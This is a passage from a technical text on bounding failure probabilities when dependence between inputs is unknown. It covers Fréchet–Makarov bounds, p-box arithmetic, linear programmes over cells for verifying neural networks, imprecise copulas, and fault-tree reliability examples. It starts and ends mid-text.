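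$$\sup_{s + t = z} \max\big(0,\ P(x_1 \ge s) + P(x_2 \ge t) - 1\big) \le P(x_1 + x_2 \ge z) \le \inf_{s + t = z} \min\big(1,\ P(x_1 \ge s) + P(x_2 \ge t)\big).$$

Andrey Kolmogorov posed the problem of finding such bounds. Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in the early 1980s, and Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer gave a proof using copulas in 1987. *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* (Schneider, 2011) gives a closed form for normal inputs with equal variances. For two standard normal inputs, the upper bound on the probability that their sum exceeds a positive threshold $z$ is $2(1 - \Phi(z/2))$, twice the probability when the inputs are comonotone.

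| Threshold | Countermonotone | Independent | Comonotone | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.159 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.0228 | 0.0455 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.000011 | 0.00135 | 0.0027 |

The copula that attains 0.0455 pairs the top 4.55% of $x_1$ with the top 4.55% of $x_2$ in opposite order. In quantile levels, $u_1 + u_2 = 1.9545$ whenever either level is above 0.9545. For example, if $x_1$ is at its 99th percentile, 2.33, then $x_2$ is at its 96.45th percentile, 1.81, and the sum is 4.13. The sum is exactly 4 when both inputs equal 2 and larger for every other pair in this group, so all 4.55% of cases are violations. Comonotone inputs produce fewer violations because they pair the largest values with each other. If both inputs equal 3, the sum of 6 counts as only one violation, although either input would have reached the threshold if paired with a 1.

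How the remaining 95.45% is paired does not matter, because both inputs are below 1.69 there. If that part is comonotone, the correlation between the inputs is about 0.99. An analyst who measured this correlation and assumed joint normality would calculate a violation probability of 0.0225, about half the true value.

With discrete inputs, the bound also depends on whether an output exactly at the threshold counts as a violation. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, trace several errors in the literature to confusion on this point. In one of their examples, two binary inputs equal 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The probability that their sum exceeds 1 is at most 0.4, but the probability that it is at least 1 can be as high as 0.9.

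### Arithmetic on p-boxes

Downs and Williamson (1990), in *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, developed numerical methods for calculating such bounds. As Zhang and Richardson describe, they also extended the bounds from sums to differences, products and quotients.

The same formulas work when the marginals are p-boxes. The upper bound never falls when an input becomes more likely to be large, so the analyst computes it from the largest values of $P(x_1 \ge s)$ and $P(x_2 \ge s)$ that the p-boxes allow. The lower bound uses the smallest values. For example, suppose $x_1$ is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is standard normal. The worst case is a mean of 1, for which the best split is 2.5 and 1.5. The upper bound on $P(x_1 + x_2 \ge 4)$ is then 0.134, compared with 0.0455 for a mean of 0.

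Calculating the bounds at every threshold gives a p-box for the sum, which can be the input to the next operation. Weights and ReLUs act on p-boxes much as they do on intervals, so an analyst can carry one p-box per neuron through a whole network without assuming anything about dependence. For subtraction, the lower bound of Downs and Williamson is sound, but Zhang and Richardson show that it can be looser than necessary if the marginals have jumps, as they do after a ReLU.

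Ferson and colleagues point out that dependence usually makes no difference if one of the two inputs is known only to lie in an interval. Suppose $x_2$ lies in [−1, 1] and $x_1$ is standard normal. The probability that their sum reaches 4 is then between $P(x_1 \ge 5)$ and $P(x_1 \ge 3)$. Assuming independence would not narrow this range, since $x_2$ could be constant at −1 or 1.

A p-box for a sum also includes distributions that no copula can produce. If two inputs are uniform on [0, 1], one copula makes their sum at least 1 with probability 1, and another makes it at least 1.5 with probability 0.5. *Sums of two dependent uniform random variables* (Chaudhary and Khandelwal, 2026) proves that these two probabilities add up to at most 1 under any copula, so the two worst cases cannot occur together. This also follows from the mean of the sum, which is always 1 but would have to be at least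 1.25 if both worst cases held. An analyst who needs the probability at only one threshold is unaffected. But a later calculation that uses the p-box has to allow for both worst cases at once, so its bounds can be wider than necessary.

### Sums of many inputs

The splitting argument extends to any number of inputs, but the bound soon becomes useless. In the earlier example with 25 standard normal inputs and a threshold of 15 for their sum, each input's share of the threshold is 0.6. An input reaches 0.6 with probability 0.27, and 25 times this is far above 1, so the upper bound is 1. Adding the inputs one at a time with p-box arithmetic gives the same bound.

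Averages give a better upper bound. Let $p$ be the probability of a violation. Over the cases where a violation occurs, the 25 inputs must together average at least 0.6. No input can average more over those cases than over the top fraction $p$ of its own distribution. The top 63% of a standard normal distribution averages 0.6, and any larger fraction averages less, so $p$ is at most 0.63. The violation probability is 0.27 under perfect correlation and 0.0014 under independence.

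The rearrangement algorithm of Puccetti and Rüschendorf searches for a dependence that comes close to the worst case. It uses a matrix in which each column holds equally likely values of one input and each row is one joint outcome. Preischl (2017), in *On Majorization in Dependence Modeling*, notes that reordering a column changes the joint distribution but not the marginals. To test whether the violation probability can be as high as $p$, the analyst fills the columns with the top share $p$ of each input's values and tries to make the smallest row sum as large as possible. The algorithm reorders one column at a time, placing its largest value in the row where the other columns have the smallest sum, its second largest where they have the second smallest, and so on. It cycles through the columns until nothing changes. With two columns, one step puts them in opposite order, the pairing that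 attained 0.0455.

With more columns, the algorithm can stop too early. Take three columns that each contain 1, 2 and 3 in increasing order, so that the row sums are 3, 6 and 9. Reversing the first column makes them 5, 6 and 7. The algorithm then stops because the first column is in the opposite order to the row sums of the other two, and the second and third columns stay as they are since, in each case, the other two add up to 4 in every row. But the rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) all add up to 6.

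The algorithm performs well in practice. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (2020) uses it to approximate the true worst case when testing analytical bounds, and *Computation of optimal transport and related hedging problems* (2018), which trains neural networks to solve the same kind of problem, reports that the rearrangement algorithm is at least as accurate in higher dimensions. But the algorithm produces one particular dependence, so the probability it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case probability. A sound upper bound needs an argument that covers every dependence, such as the one with averages. The algorithm is also designed for sums and similar functions, whereas a network's output can rise and fall as an input increases.

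### A linear programme over cells

Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, describes a method that works for any function. It divides the inputs into cells and finds the smallest and largest output of the model in each. Instead of computing the mass $p_k$ of each cell $k$ from a known copula, the method treats these masses as unknowns. They have to be non-negative, and for every input $i$ and slice $j$, the cells that use the slice must add up to its mass $m_{ij}$:

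$$\sum_{k:\ k_i = j} p_k = m_{ij}.$$

The upper bound on the violation probability comes from maximising the total mass of the cells that may contain a violation, and the lower bound comes from minimising the total mass of the cells known to contain only violations. Both problems are linear programmes, for which reliable solvers exist. The bounds are sound because the true joint distribution, whatever it is, gives the cells masses that satisfy these constraints.

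For example, suppose a network adds two inputs that are uniform on [0, 1], and a sum of 1.5 or more is a violation. If each input's range is divided into four equal slices, the cell where both inputs are in their top slices consists entirely of violations. The two cells that combine a top slice with the slice below it are undecided, and the others are safe apart from a few corner points with probability zero. The three cells that are not safe can have a total probability of at most 0.5, reached by putting 0.25 in each undecided cell. Pairing the upper halves of the inputs in opposite order achieves this bound, so 0.5 is the exact maximum violation probability. Comonotone inputs give a violation probability of only 0.25.

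Iskandar designed the method for black-box models, such as those used in health economics, and finds the extreme outputs by numerical optimisation. In a worked example with four inputs, Iskandar evaluates the model only at the 16 corners of each cell. This is not safe for a neural network, because its extreme outputs can occur inside a cell. For example, on the interval [−1, 1], the network $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ outputs 1 at both ends but 0 in the middle, so checking only the ends would miss any violation that consists of a low output.

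A worst-case verifier solves this problem by computing an interval that contains every output in the cell. The only change to the zonotope method of Goubault and colleagues would be to replace the product of the slice masses with the linear programme.

Iskandar also draws random samples for inputs whose distributions are precisely known, which gives estimates instead of sound bounds. To allow for unknown dependence between these inputs and the others, Iskandar divides both into slices, which avoids the sampling error.

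The main obstacle is the number of cells, which is the product of the numbers of slices, while the number of constraints is only their sum.

| Inputs | Slices per input | Cells | Marginal constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 | 600,000 | 146 |
| 9 (rocket landing) | 10 | 1 billion | 90 |
| 20 | 5 | 95 trillion | 100 |
| 784 (image) | 2 | about $10^{236}$ | 1,568 |

For ACAS Xu, the method looks practical. Goubault and colleagues analysed all 600,000 cells in 40 to 52 seconds per network, and standard solvers can handle a linear programme with that many unknowns and so few constraints. The method is not practical with 20 inputs. Iskandar suggests examining a representative subset of the cells, but the bounds then remain sound only if every unexamined cell counts as undecided, and the maximisation would place as much probability mass in those cells as the constraints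 allow.

### Bounds without cells

The dual of the linear programme assigns a multiplier to every slice of every input. Suppose that, for every cell, the multipliers of its slices add up to at least 1 if the cell may contain a violation, and to at least 0 otherwise. The violation probability is then at most the sum, over all slices, of the multiplier times the slice's mass. In the example with two uniform inputs, a multiplier of 1 for each top slice and 0 for the others gives the bound 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Any multipliers that meet these conditions give a sound bound, even if they are not optimal, so an analyst can check a solver's answer without relying on the solver's rounding.

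The simplest prices need only one run of a worst-case verifier. If the verifier proves that a box of inputs contains no violation, every violation has at least one input outside its side of the box. The violation probability is therefore at most

$$\sum_i P(x_i \text{ lies outside its side of the box}),$$

whatever the dependence. For an image with 784 pixels, this bound is 0.01 if each pixel leaves its range with probability 1 in 78,400. With independent noise, the probability that at least one pixel leaves its range would be 0.00995, so an analyst gains almost nothing by assuming independence here.

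However, the method needs a large safe box. With Gaussian noise, the range for each pixel must extend about 4.4 standard deviations in both directions. If the output adds up many inputs with similar weights, violations occur while every input is well within that range. For example, the 25-input sum reaches 15 when every input is at 0.6.

### Unknown dependence at every layer

P-box arithmetic avoids cells, but it does not keep track of how the results of its operations depend on each other. If the analyst allows for any dependence between the neurons of each layer, the bounds are sound because the true dependence is among those allowed, but they are much wider than necessary.

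In the small network, $y_2$ is the sum of the hidden neurons $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. With independent uniform inputs, each hidden neuron reaches 1 with probability 0.25. If the dependence between the neurons is unknown, their sum can reach 2 with probability up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The lower bound is 0.0625, the probability that one neuron reaches 2 on its own. These limits explain why the uncoupled DSIs of Goubault and colleagues gave bounds of 0.062 and 0.502 even with 1,000 slices.

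For normal inputs, Goubault and colleagues report that $P(y_2 \ge 2)$ lies between 0 and 0.2 if the inputs are independent, and between 0 and 0.59 if their dependence is unknown. But $x_1$ alone determines whether $y_2 \ge 2$, so the true probability is about 0.067 in both cases, and the increase in the upper bound from 0.2 to 0.59 comes entirely from the method.

The sharp bounds for sums reproduce both figures if the standard deviations are 2/3 and 1/3. Each hidden neuron reaches 1 with probability 0.09 if the inputs are independent, and with probability at most 0.29 if their dependence is unknown. The second layer doubles both numbers, to 0.18 and 0.59. $x_1 - x_2$ reaches 1 most often when high values of $x_1$ occur with low values of $x_2$, and $x_1 + x_2$ when high values of both occur together. No single copula can do both, but the calculation for the second layer does not take this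 into account. If each layer of a deeper network only doubled the upper bound, six layers would multiply it by 64.

The linear programme allows for unknown dependence only once, between the inputs, and the verifier propagates each cell through all the layers. For $y_2 \ge 2$, whether a cell is safe depends almost entirely on its slice of $x_1$, and the constraints fix the total mass of each slice, so the bounds approach the true probability as the slices become narrower. For the property $y_1 \le -1$ on the same network, with uniform inputs, the programme gives the exact range, 0 to 0.25, with four slices per input, and only information about the dependence can narrow that range.

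## Describing dependence that is only partly known

An analyst often knows something about how the inputs depend on each other without knowing the copula. This partial knowledge leaves a set of possible copulas, and sound bounds on the violation probability must hold for all of them. Analysts usually describe such a set by the lowest and highest values its copulas take at each point. These lower and upper bounds need not be copulas themselves, and some plausible-looking pairs of bounds have no copula between them.

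### What partial knowledge rules out

In the simplest case, one parameter is known only to lie within a range. An engineer might be confident that two sensor errors have a Gaussian copula with a correlation $r$ between 0.2 and 0.6. A Gaussian copula rises at every point as $r$ rises, so the copulas with $r = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$ are the lower and upper bounds.

An engineer might know only the sign of the dependence between two inputs. The inputs have positive quadrant dependence if their copula satisfies $C(u, v) \ge uv$ at every point, so they are both low, and both high, at least as often as independent inputs would be. Negative quadrant dependence reverses the inequality. Each condition is stronger than a correlation of the same sign, because it applies at every pair of levels.

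Data may also fix the copula at some points. Suppose the analyst knows that $C(a, b) = \theta$. A copula never falls when one of its arguments rises, and it never rises by more than the argument does. Writing $x^+$ for $\max(0, x)$, this gives

$$\max\big(W(u,v),\ \theta - (a-u)^+ - (b-v)^+\big) \le C(u,v) \le \min\big(M(u,v),\ \theta + (u-a)^+ + (v-b)^+\big).$$

An analyst who knows the copula's values throughout a region can apply the formula at each point there and keep the tightest bounds. Peter Tankov used these improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds in 2011 to price financial options. Thibaut Lux and Antonis Papapantoleon extended them to more than two variables in 2017.

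Roger Nelsen and co-authors derived bounds for a known Kendall's tau in 2001. If $C(a, b) = \theta$, the largest tau the copula can have is $1 - 4(a - \theta)(b - \theta)$, so a known tau of $t$ rules out any $\theta$ for which this maximum is below $t$. Solving for $\theta$ gives the lower bound, and a similar argument gives the upper one:

$$\tfrac12\Big[u + v - \sqrt{(u-v)^2 + 1 - t}\Big] \le C(u,v) \le \tfrac12\Big[u + v - 1 + \sqrt{(u+v-1)^2 + 1 + t}\Big].$$

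The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds still apply wherever they are tighter. If the analyst knows only a range for tau, the lower bound uses the smallest tau in that range and the upper bound uses the largest.

The table applies these bounds to two events from earlier sections. In the first, both inputs exceed their 99th percentiles. The second is the violation $y_1 \le -1$ in the small network with uniform inputs. With four slices per input, the probability of this violation lies between $C(0.75, 0.75) - 0.5$ and $C(0.5, 0.75) - 0.25$.

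| What the analyst knows | Both above 99th percentile | $y_1 \le -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Kendall's tau is 0.5 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.25 |
| $C(0.5, 0.5) = 0.1$ | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Positive quadrant dependence | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.062 to 0.25 |
| Negative quadrant dependence | 0 to 0.0001 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Gaussian copula, $r$ from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0003 to 0.0019 | 0.083 to 0.204 |

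Knowing that tau is 0.5 does not narrow the range of possible probabilities for either event. The probability of the first event can be anywhere from 0 to 0.01 for any tau between −0.96 and 0.9996, because tau averages over the whole distribution. But knowing that the dependence is negative at every level lowers the upper bound by a factor of 100.

Even detailed knowledge of the joint distribution may not constrain the probability in the corner that matters. Suppose the analyst knows that the copula equals the Gumbel copula with $\theta = 2$ wherever both levels are at most 0.9. The probability that both inputs exceed their 99th percentiles can still be anything from 0 to 0.01. Information closer to the corner is more useful. If both inputs exceed their 95th percentiles with probability 0.004, the probability that both exceed their 99th percentiles is at most 0.004.

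For events that are not simple corner regions, the analyst can add partial knowledge of the dependence to the linear programme over cells. A bound on the copula's value at a grid point is one more linear constraint. A known value of Kendall's tau cannot be added directly, because tau is quadratic in the cell masses, but the pointwise bounds it implies on the copula can.

### A parameter range is not a pair of bounds

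The Gaussian copulas with $r$ between 0.2 and 0.6 form a much smaller set than all the copulas that lie between the $r = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$ copulas at every point. Both sets give the same range for the probability that both inputs exceed their 99th percentiles, because that probability depends on the copula's value at only one point. For other events, the two ranges can be very different.

For example, suppose a network outputs $|x_1 - x_2|$ for two standard normal inputs, and an output of 0.01 or less is a violation. The violation probability is 0.006 for a Gaussian copula with $r = 0.2$ and 0.009 for one with $r = 0.6$. A copula of a different shape can match the Gaussian copula with $r = 0.4$ except when both levels are between 0.35 and 0.65, which has a probability of about 0.097. In those cases the two levels are always equal, but each level occurs as often as it does under the Gaussian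 copula. The new copula exceeds the $r = 0.4$ copula by at most 0.025, and only inside that box, where the upper bound exceeds the $r = 0.4$ copula by at least 0.027. The new copula therefore stays between the bounds, but its violation probability is at least 0.097, more than ten times the Gaussian maximum.

The larger set still leaves out some realistic alternatives. None of its copulas makes both inputs exceed a high level more often than the Gaussian copula with $r = 0.6$ does, so none has upper tail dependence. The set therefore excludes every t copula and every Gumbel copula. An engineer who doubts the Gaussian assumption because of its tails needs a higher upper bound.

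### Quasi-copulas

The pointwise minimum of a set of copulas may not be a copula, even if the set has only two members. An example is a pair of copulas for two inputs whose levels are each divided into low, middle and high thirds. One copula pairs low with low, middle with high and high with middle, and the other pairs low with middle, middle with low and high with high.

| Point | First copula | Second copula | Lower of the two |
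|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the values in the last column, the volume of the central box is 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 = −1/3, which cannot be a probability. This happens because the lowest value comes from the second copula at the first point and from the first copula at the last point, and no single distribution gives both values.

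These lowest values form a quasi-copula, which is a function $Q$ on the unit square with three properties:

- It has the same edge values as a copula, $Q(u, 0) = Q(0, v) = 0$, $Q(u, 1) = u$ and $Q(1, v) = v$.
- It never falls when an argument rises.
- It satisfies the Lipschitz condition $|Q(u_2, v_2) - Q(u_1, v_1)| \le |u_2 - u_1| + |v_2 - v_1|$.

Every copula is a quasi-copula, and taking the lowest or highest value of a set of quasi-copulas at each point gives another quasi-copula. A quasi-copula gives a non-negative volume to every box that touches an edge of the unit square, but it can give an interior box a negative volume.

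No box can have a volume below −1/3. Suppose an interior box has volume $-m$, and extend its sides to divide the unit square into nine boxes. The interior box and any one of its four neighbours together form a box that reaches the edge of the square. This larger box must have a non-negative volume, so each neighbour has a volume of at least $m$. The four corner boxes also have non-negative volumes, and the nine volumes add up to 1, so $4m - m \le 1$ and $m$ is at most 1/3.

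Using the lower quasi-copula to assign masses to cells could therefore produce negative masses and an unsound result. Bounding a cell's mass requires values from both the lower and the upper function.

### Imprecise copulas and the empty set

Montes, Miranda and colleagues (2015), in *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting*, introduced the imprecise copula to describe such a pair of functions. For any box, let $a$ be its bottom left corner, $c$ its top right corner, and $b$ and $d$ the other two. An imprecise copula is a pair $(\underline{C}, \overline{C})$ that has the edge values of a copula and satisfies four inequalities for every box:

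$$\begin{aligned}
\overline{C}(a) + \underline{C}(c) &\ge \underline{C}(b) + \underline{C}(d), \\
\underline{C}(a) + \overline{C}(c) &\ge \underline{C}(b) + \underline{C}(d), \\
\overline{C}(a) + \overline{C}(c) &\ge \overline{C}(b) + \underline{C}(d), \\
\overline{C}(a) + \overline{C}(c) &\ge \underline{C}(b) + \overline{C}(d).
\end{aligned}$$

Each inequality holds because a copula assigns no rectangle a negative volume. For the first, any copula $C$ in the set satisfies $C(c) \ge C(b) + C(d) - C(a)$. Replacing the values on the right with their bounds gives $C(c) \ge \underline{C}(b) + \underline{C}(d) - \overline{C}(a)$. This holds for every copula in the set, so it also holds for the lowest value at $c$.

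The lowest and highest values of any set of copulas therefore form an imprecise copula. Montes and colleagues also proved that the four inequalities imply that both functions are quasi-copulas and that $\underline{C}$ never exceeds $\overline{C}$. They left open whether every imprecise copula comes from a set of copulas in this way.

Omladič and Stopar (2019), in *Final Solution to the Problem of Relating a True Copula*, showed that the answer is no, and that there may not even be one copula between the bounds. Their counterexample uses a grid of ten by ten cells. In one region of 21 cells, the lower function gives a total mass of −7/50. This total is a sum of function values at the region's corners, some added and some subtracted. It is largest when the added values come from the upper function and the subtracted values from the lower one. The upper function is 1/50 higher at each of the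 six corners where values are added, so the total is still at most −1/50, whereas a copula must give the region a total of at least 0. The pair still satisfies the four inequalities because each of them concerns only one box.

The same calculation gives a general test for whether any copula fits. Take a finite collection of boxes $R$, which may overlap or repeat. For each point $x$, let $m(x)$ be the number of times it is a bottom left or top right corner, minus the number of times it is one of the other two corners. The largest total volume that the bounds allow is

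$$L(R) = \sum_{m(x) > 0} m(x)\,\overline{C}(x) + \sum_{m(x) < 0} m(x)\,\underline{C}(x).$$

If $L(R)$ is negative for some collection, there is no copula between the bounds. Omladič and Stopar also proved that there is one if $L(R)$ is never negative. On a finite grid, they raise the lower function at one point at a time, as far as the test allows, until no box has a negative volume. Repeating this on ever finer grids gives a copula on the whole square in the limit.

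There are too many collections of boxes to check one by one, but on a finite grid the linear programme over cells tests the same condition once the analyst adds the bounds at each grid point as constraints. If the programme has no solution, no copula satisfies the bounds, and the dual problem gives a collection of boxes that proves it.

This check matters most when the bounds come from different sources, such as an expert's judgement and an old dataset, which could contradict each other. If the set of copulas is empty, any statement about all its members is true. A verifier could then report a violation probability of at most 0.001, and the bound would be meaningless even if the calculation was correct.

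### Coherent bounds

An imprecise copula is coherent if its bounds are tight, meaning that at each point the lower bound is the infimum, and the upper bound the supremum, of the copulas between them. If at least one copula lies between the bounds but the bounds are not tight, results computed from the bounds are still sound but may be wider than necessary.

Omladič and Stopar also gave a test for coherence. It checks the upper function at a point $x$ by taking the smallest value of $L(R)/|m(x)|$ over all collections for which $m(x)$ is negative. This is how far the lower function can rise at $x$ before the test for a copula fails. The upper function is tight if this amount is at least $\overline{C}(x) - \underline{C}(x)$ at every point. The check for the lower function uses the collections for which $m(x)$ is positive. On a finite grid, an analyst can instead use the linear programme to minimise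 and maximise the copula's value at each point, and replace any loose bound with the result.

Even coherent bounds may allow more copulas than the analyst intended. The Gaussian copulas with $r = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$ are coherent bounds because each is itself a copula in the set, but the rearranged copula also lies between them.

### Bounds on a finite grid

Košir, Perrone and Stopar (2026), in *Dense Alternating Sign Matrices and Imprecise Copulas*, found a class of bounds on finite grids that are always coherent. They divide each input into $n$ slices of equal probability and consider bounds whose values are all multiples of $1/n$. Multiplying the cell volumes by $n$ then gives an alternating sign matrix, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. The nonzero entries in each row and column alternate in sign and add up to 1. The quasi-copula from the example with three slices corresponds to

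$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix of this kind is dense if no row or column has a zero between two nonzero entries, as is the case here. Košir and colleagues proved that an imprecise copula is coherent if both its bounds correspond to dense matrices. For matrices that are not dense, they report a construction for every $n \geq 17$ that satisfies the four inequalities but has no copula between its bounds.

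Seventeen slices per input is coarse for verification, since the benchmarks on the small network used up to 1,000, so the four inequalities are not a sufficient check at practical resolutions. The positive result will seldom apply directly, because bounds estimated from data are rarely multiples of $1/n$, let alone dense. The linear programme has neither restriction.

### Sklar's theorem with imprecise marginals

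If the marginals are p-boxes, only one direction of Sklar's theorem survives in its simple form. Montes and colleagues proved that combining two p-boxes with a set of copulas gives tight bounds on the joint distribution function:

$$\underline{C}\big(\underline{F}_1(x_1), \underline{F}_2(x_2)\big) \le F(x_1, x_2) \le \overline{C}\big(\overline{F}_1(x_1), \overline{F}_2(x_2)\big).$$

Not all tight bounds on a joint distribution function come from marginal p-boxes and an imprecise copula. One counterexample uses only two candidate joint distributions, for an input $x_1$ with values 1, 2 and 3 and an input $x_2$ with values 1 and 2.

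| Event | First distribution | Second distribution | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 1$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 \le 2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $x_2 \le 1$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $x_1 \le 2$ and $x_2 \le 1$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A lower copula would have to map the marginal values 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.1 for the fourth event and to 0.2 for the fifth, which no function can do.

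Omladič and Stopar (2019) restored the missing direction of Sklar's theorem in *A Full Scale Sklar's Theorem in the Imprecise Setting*. If the marginals are known exactly, tight bounds on the joint distribution function always come from a coherent imprecise copula. If the marginals are uncertain, the theorem needs a separate coherent imprecise copula for each possible pair of marginals.

One of their examples shows why a single imprecise copula is not enough. Suppose two comonotone inputs are either both uniform on [0, 0.5] or both uniform on [0.5, 1]. The copula is $M$ in both cases, but the bounds on the joint distribution function also admit every dependence between two inputs that are uniform on [0, 0.5]. The lower bound is the joint distribution function for the upper range. It is 0 unless both inputs exceed 0.5, where every joint distribution function for the lower range equals 1, so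 it excludes none of them. Combining the marginals and the copula into joint bounds too early can therefore lose all the information about dependence, so it is safer to store them separately for as long as possible.

### What independence means for p-boxes

Independence has only one meaning when the marginals are exact, but several when they are p-boxes. These meanings can give different violation probabilities, for example when each of two sensors works with a probability known only to lie between 0.5 and 1.

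Under strong independence, each sensor has some exact probability of working, and the joint distribution is the product of the two sensors' distributions. Both sensors then work with probability at least 0.25, and exactly one fails with probability at most 0.5.

Epistemic independence requires that learning the state of one sensor would not change the bounds on the other. Montes and colleagues give a model with the same marginal bounds that meets their definition, but in which the probability that both sensors work is at least 0.375. This model excludes the case where both sensors have a failure probability of 0.5, which strong independence allows.

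A verifier that uses DSIs usually multiplies masses instead. Each sensor's DSI gives mass 0.5 to "works" and mass 0.5 to "works or fails", so each of the four cells has mass 0.25. Both sensors work with probability at least 0.25, as under strong independence. But three of the four cells allow exactly one sensor to fail, so the upper bound for that event is 0.75, compared with 0.5 under strong independence. In the cell where each sensor may work or fail, the method allows any dependence between them, including that one fails exactly when the other works.

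"The copula" can mean the copula of the inputs themselves or the copula that determines how often each combination of focal elements, called a cell, occurs. If the inputs have copula $C$ and their marginals lie within the p-boxes, each input lies in the focal element that corresponds to its quantile level. Weighting the cells by their volumes under $C$ therefore gives sound bounds. However, the weighted cells also allow inputs with other copulas. In the extreme case where the analyst knows only the range of each input, there is a single cell, which has mass 1 under every copula, so choosing the independence copula does not exclude any dependence between the inputs.

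## Bounded copula families in reliability and uncertainty analysis

Reliability engineers estimating how often a structure or machine will fail seldom know exactly how the causes of failure depend on each other. Some bound the dependence, and others weight several candidate copulas by how well they fit the data. The choice matters most when a design relies on redundancy and less when the marginals are very uncertain.

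### Two components that can fail together

Suppose a system has two components and each fails with probability 0.01. The probability that both fail is 0.0001 if they are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.01 if their dependence is unknown. The probability that at least one fails is 0.0199 under independence and between 0.01 and 0.02 without that assumption. As with the two sensors in the earlier example, assuming independence is risky mainly if one component is a backup for the other. Engineers add backups because multiplying two small probabilities gives a much smaller one, but this calculation is only valid if the failures are independent. If they are not, the system could fail up to 100 times as often as the engineer expects.

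For two events that either happen or do not, the ordinary correlation coefficient $\rho$ describes the dependence completely. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use a formula that Lucas published in 1995 for credit defaults. If the events have probabilities $a$ and $b$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | At least one fails |
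|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0189 |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 0.0169 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If two components each fail with probability 0.01, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the probability that both fail. Negative correlation cannot compensate much, because the correlation cannot be below about −0.01. In general, the marginals limit the possible correlations. For events with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation must lie between about −0.33 and 0.76, and putting −1 into the formula for the joint probability gives a negative result. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues handle this by returning the nearest Fréchet limit whenever the correlation is out of range.

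The same formula gives bounds if the engineer knows only a range for each quantity. The result rises with both probabilities and with the correlation, so evaluating the formula once at the lower ends of the ranges and once at the upper ends gives the bounds. If one event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the other between 0.45 and 0.5, and the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.4, the probability that both events occur is between 0.050 and 0.242. A correlation range of −1 to 1 reproduces the Fréchet inequalities.

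### A pressure tank

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues applied this to a standard example of a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a system failure down into component failures joined by "and" and "or". The system fails if the tank fails, if relay K2 fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of the on-switch, the timer relay and relay K1. The engineer knows each failure probability only within a range. In failures per million, the ranges are 4.5 to 5.5 for the tank, 50 to 150 for both the pressure switch and the timer relay, and 25 to 35 for each of the other three.

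In a second version of the analysis, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues represented the failure probability of each of the three relays with a confidence box, a p-box that expresses how precisely limited test data determine that probability. The system's failure probability is then uncertain too, so they calculated the probability that it meets the requirement of at most 100 per million.

| Dependence between failures | Failures per million | Probability of meeting the requirement |
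|---|---|---|
| Independent | 29.5 to 40.5 | 0.969 to 1 |
| Mixed assumptions | 29.5 to 65.5 | 0.88 to 1 |
| Unknown | 25.0 to 190.5 | 0 to 1 |

Almost all the extra risk comes from the tree's single AND gate. Under independence, the pressure switch and one of the other three components fail together at most 0.033 times per million. If the dependence is unknown, they can fail together up to 150 times per million, about 4,500 times as often. The tank and relay K2 contribute at most 40.5 per million in either case. In the mixed case, the correlation of 0.15 between the pressure switch's failure and the failure of the other three adds about 25 per million to the upper limit by itself.

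A plausible copula can produce the worst case. It occurs if the pressure switch and the timer relay always fail together, for example because of a shared wiring fault, and never fail at the same time as the tank or relay K2.

### Uncertain probabilities that are themselves dependent

The failures of two components can be dependent even if neither causes the other. Suppose two relays each come from either a good batch, with failure probability 0.001, or a bad batch, with failure probability 0.019. The batches are equally likely, so each relay's average failure probability is 0.01. The failures are independent once the batches are known.

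The average probability that both relays fail is 0.0001 if they come from separate batches and 0.00018 if they come from the same batch. Sharing a batch also raises the probability that both relays are bad from 1/4 to 1/2, which could decide whether the system meets its requirement.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues call the dependence between the failures "lower-level" and the dependence between the uncertain probabilities "upper-level". They found that the upper-level copula can affect the result as much as the correlation between the failures. As far as they know, analysts generally assume upper-level independence without examining that assumption. The question of upper-level dependence also arises for a neural network if the noise levels of two sensors are uncertain and both are estimated from one calibration.

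### Dependence caused by a shared shock

If an engineer knows why components fail together, the mechanism can determine the copula. In a shock model, each component has its own source of fatal shocks, and a further source affects both. The first component fails at the earlier of its own shock and the shared one, so its lifetime is $\min(X, Z)$, and the lifetime of the second is $\min(Y, Z)$. The times $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are independent. If the components survive with probabilities $u$ and $v$, both survive with probability

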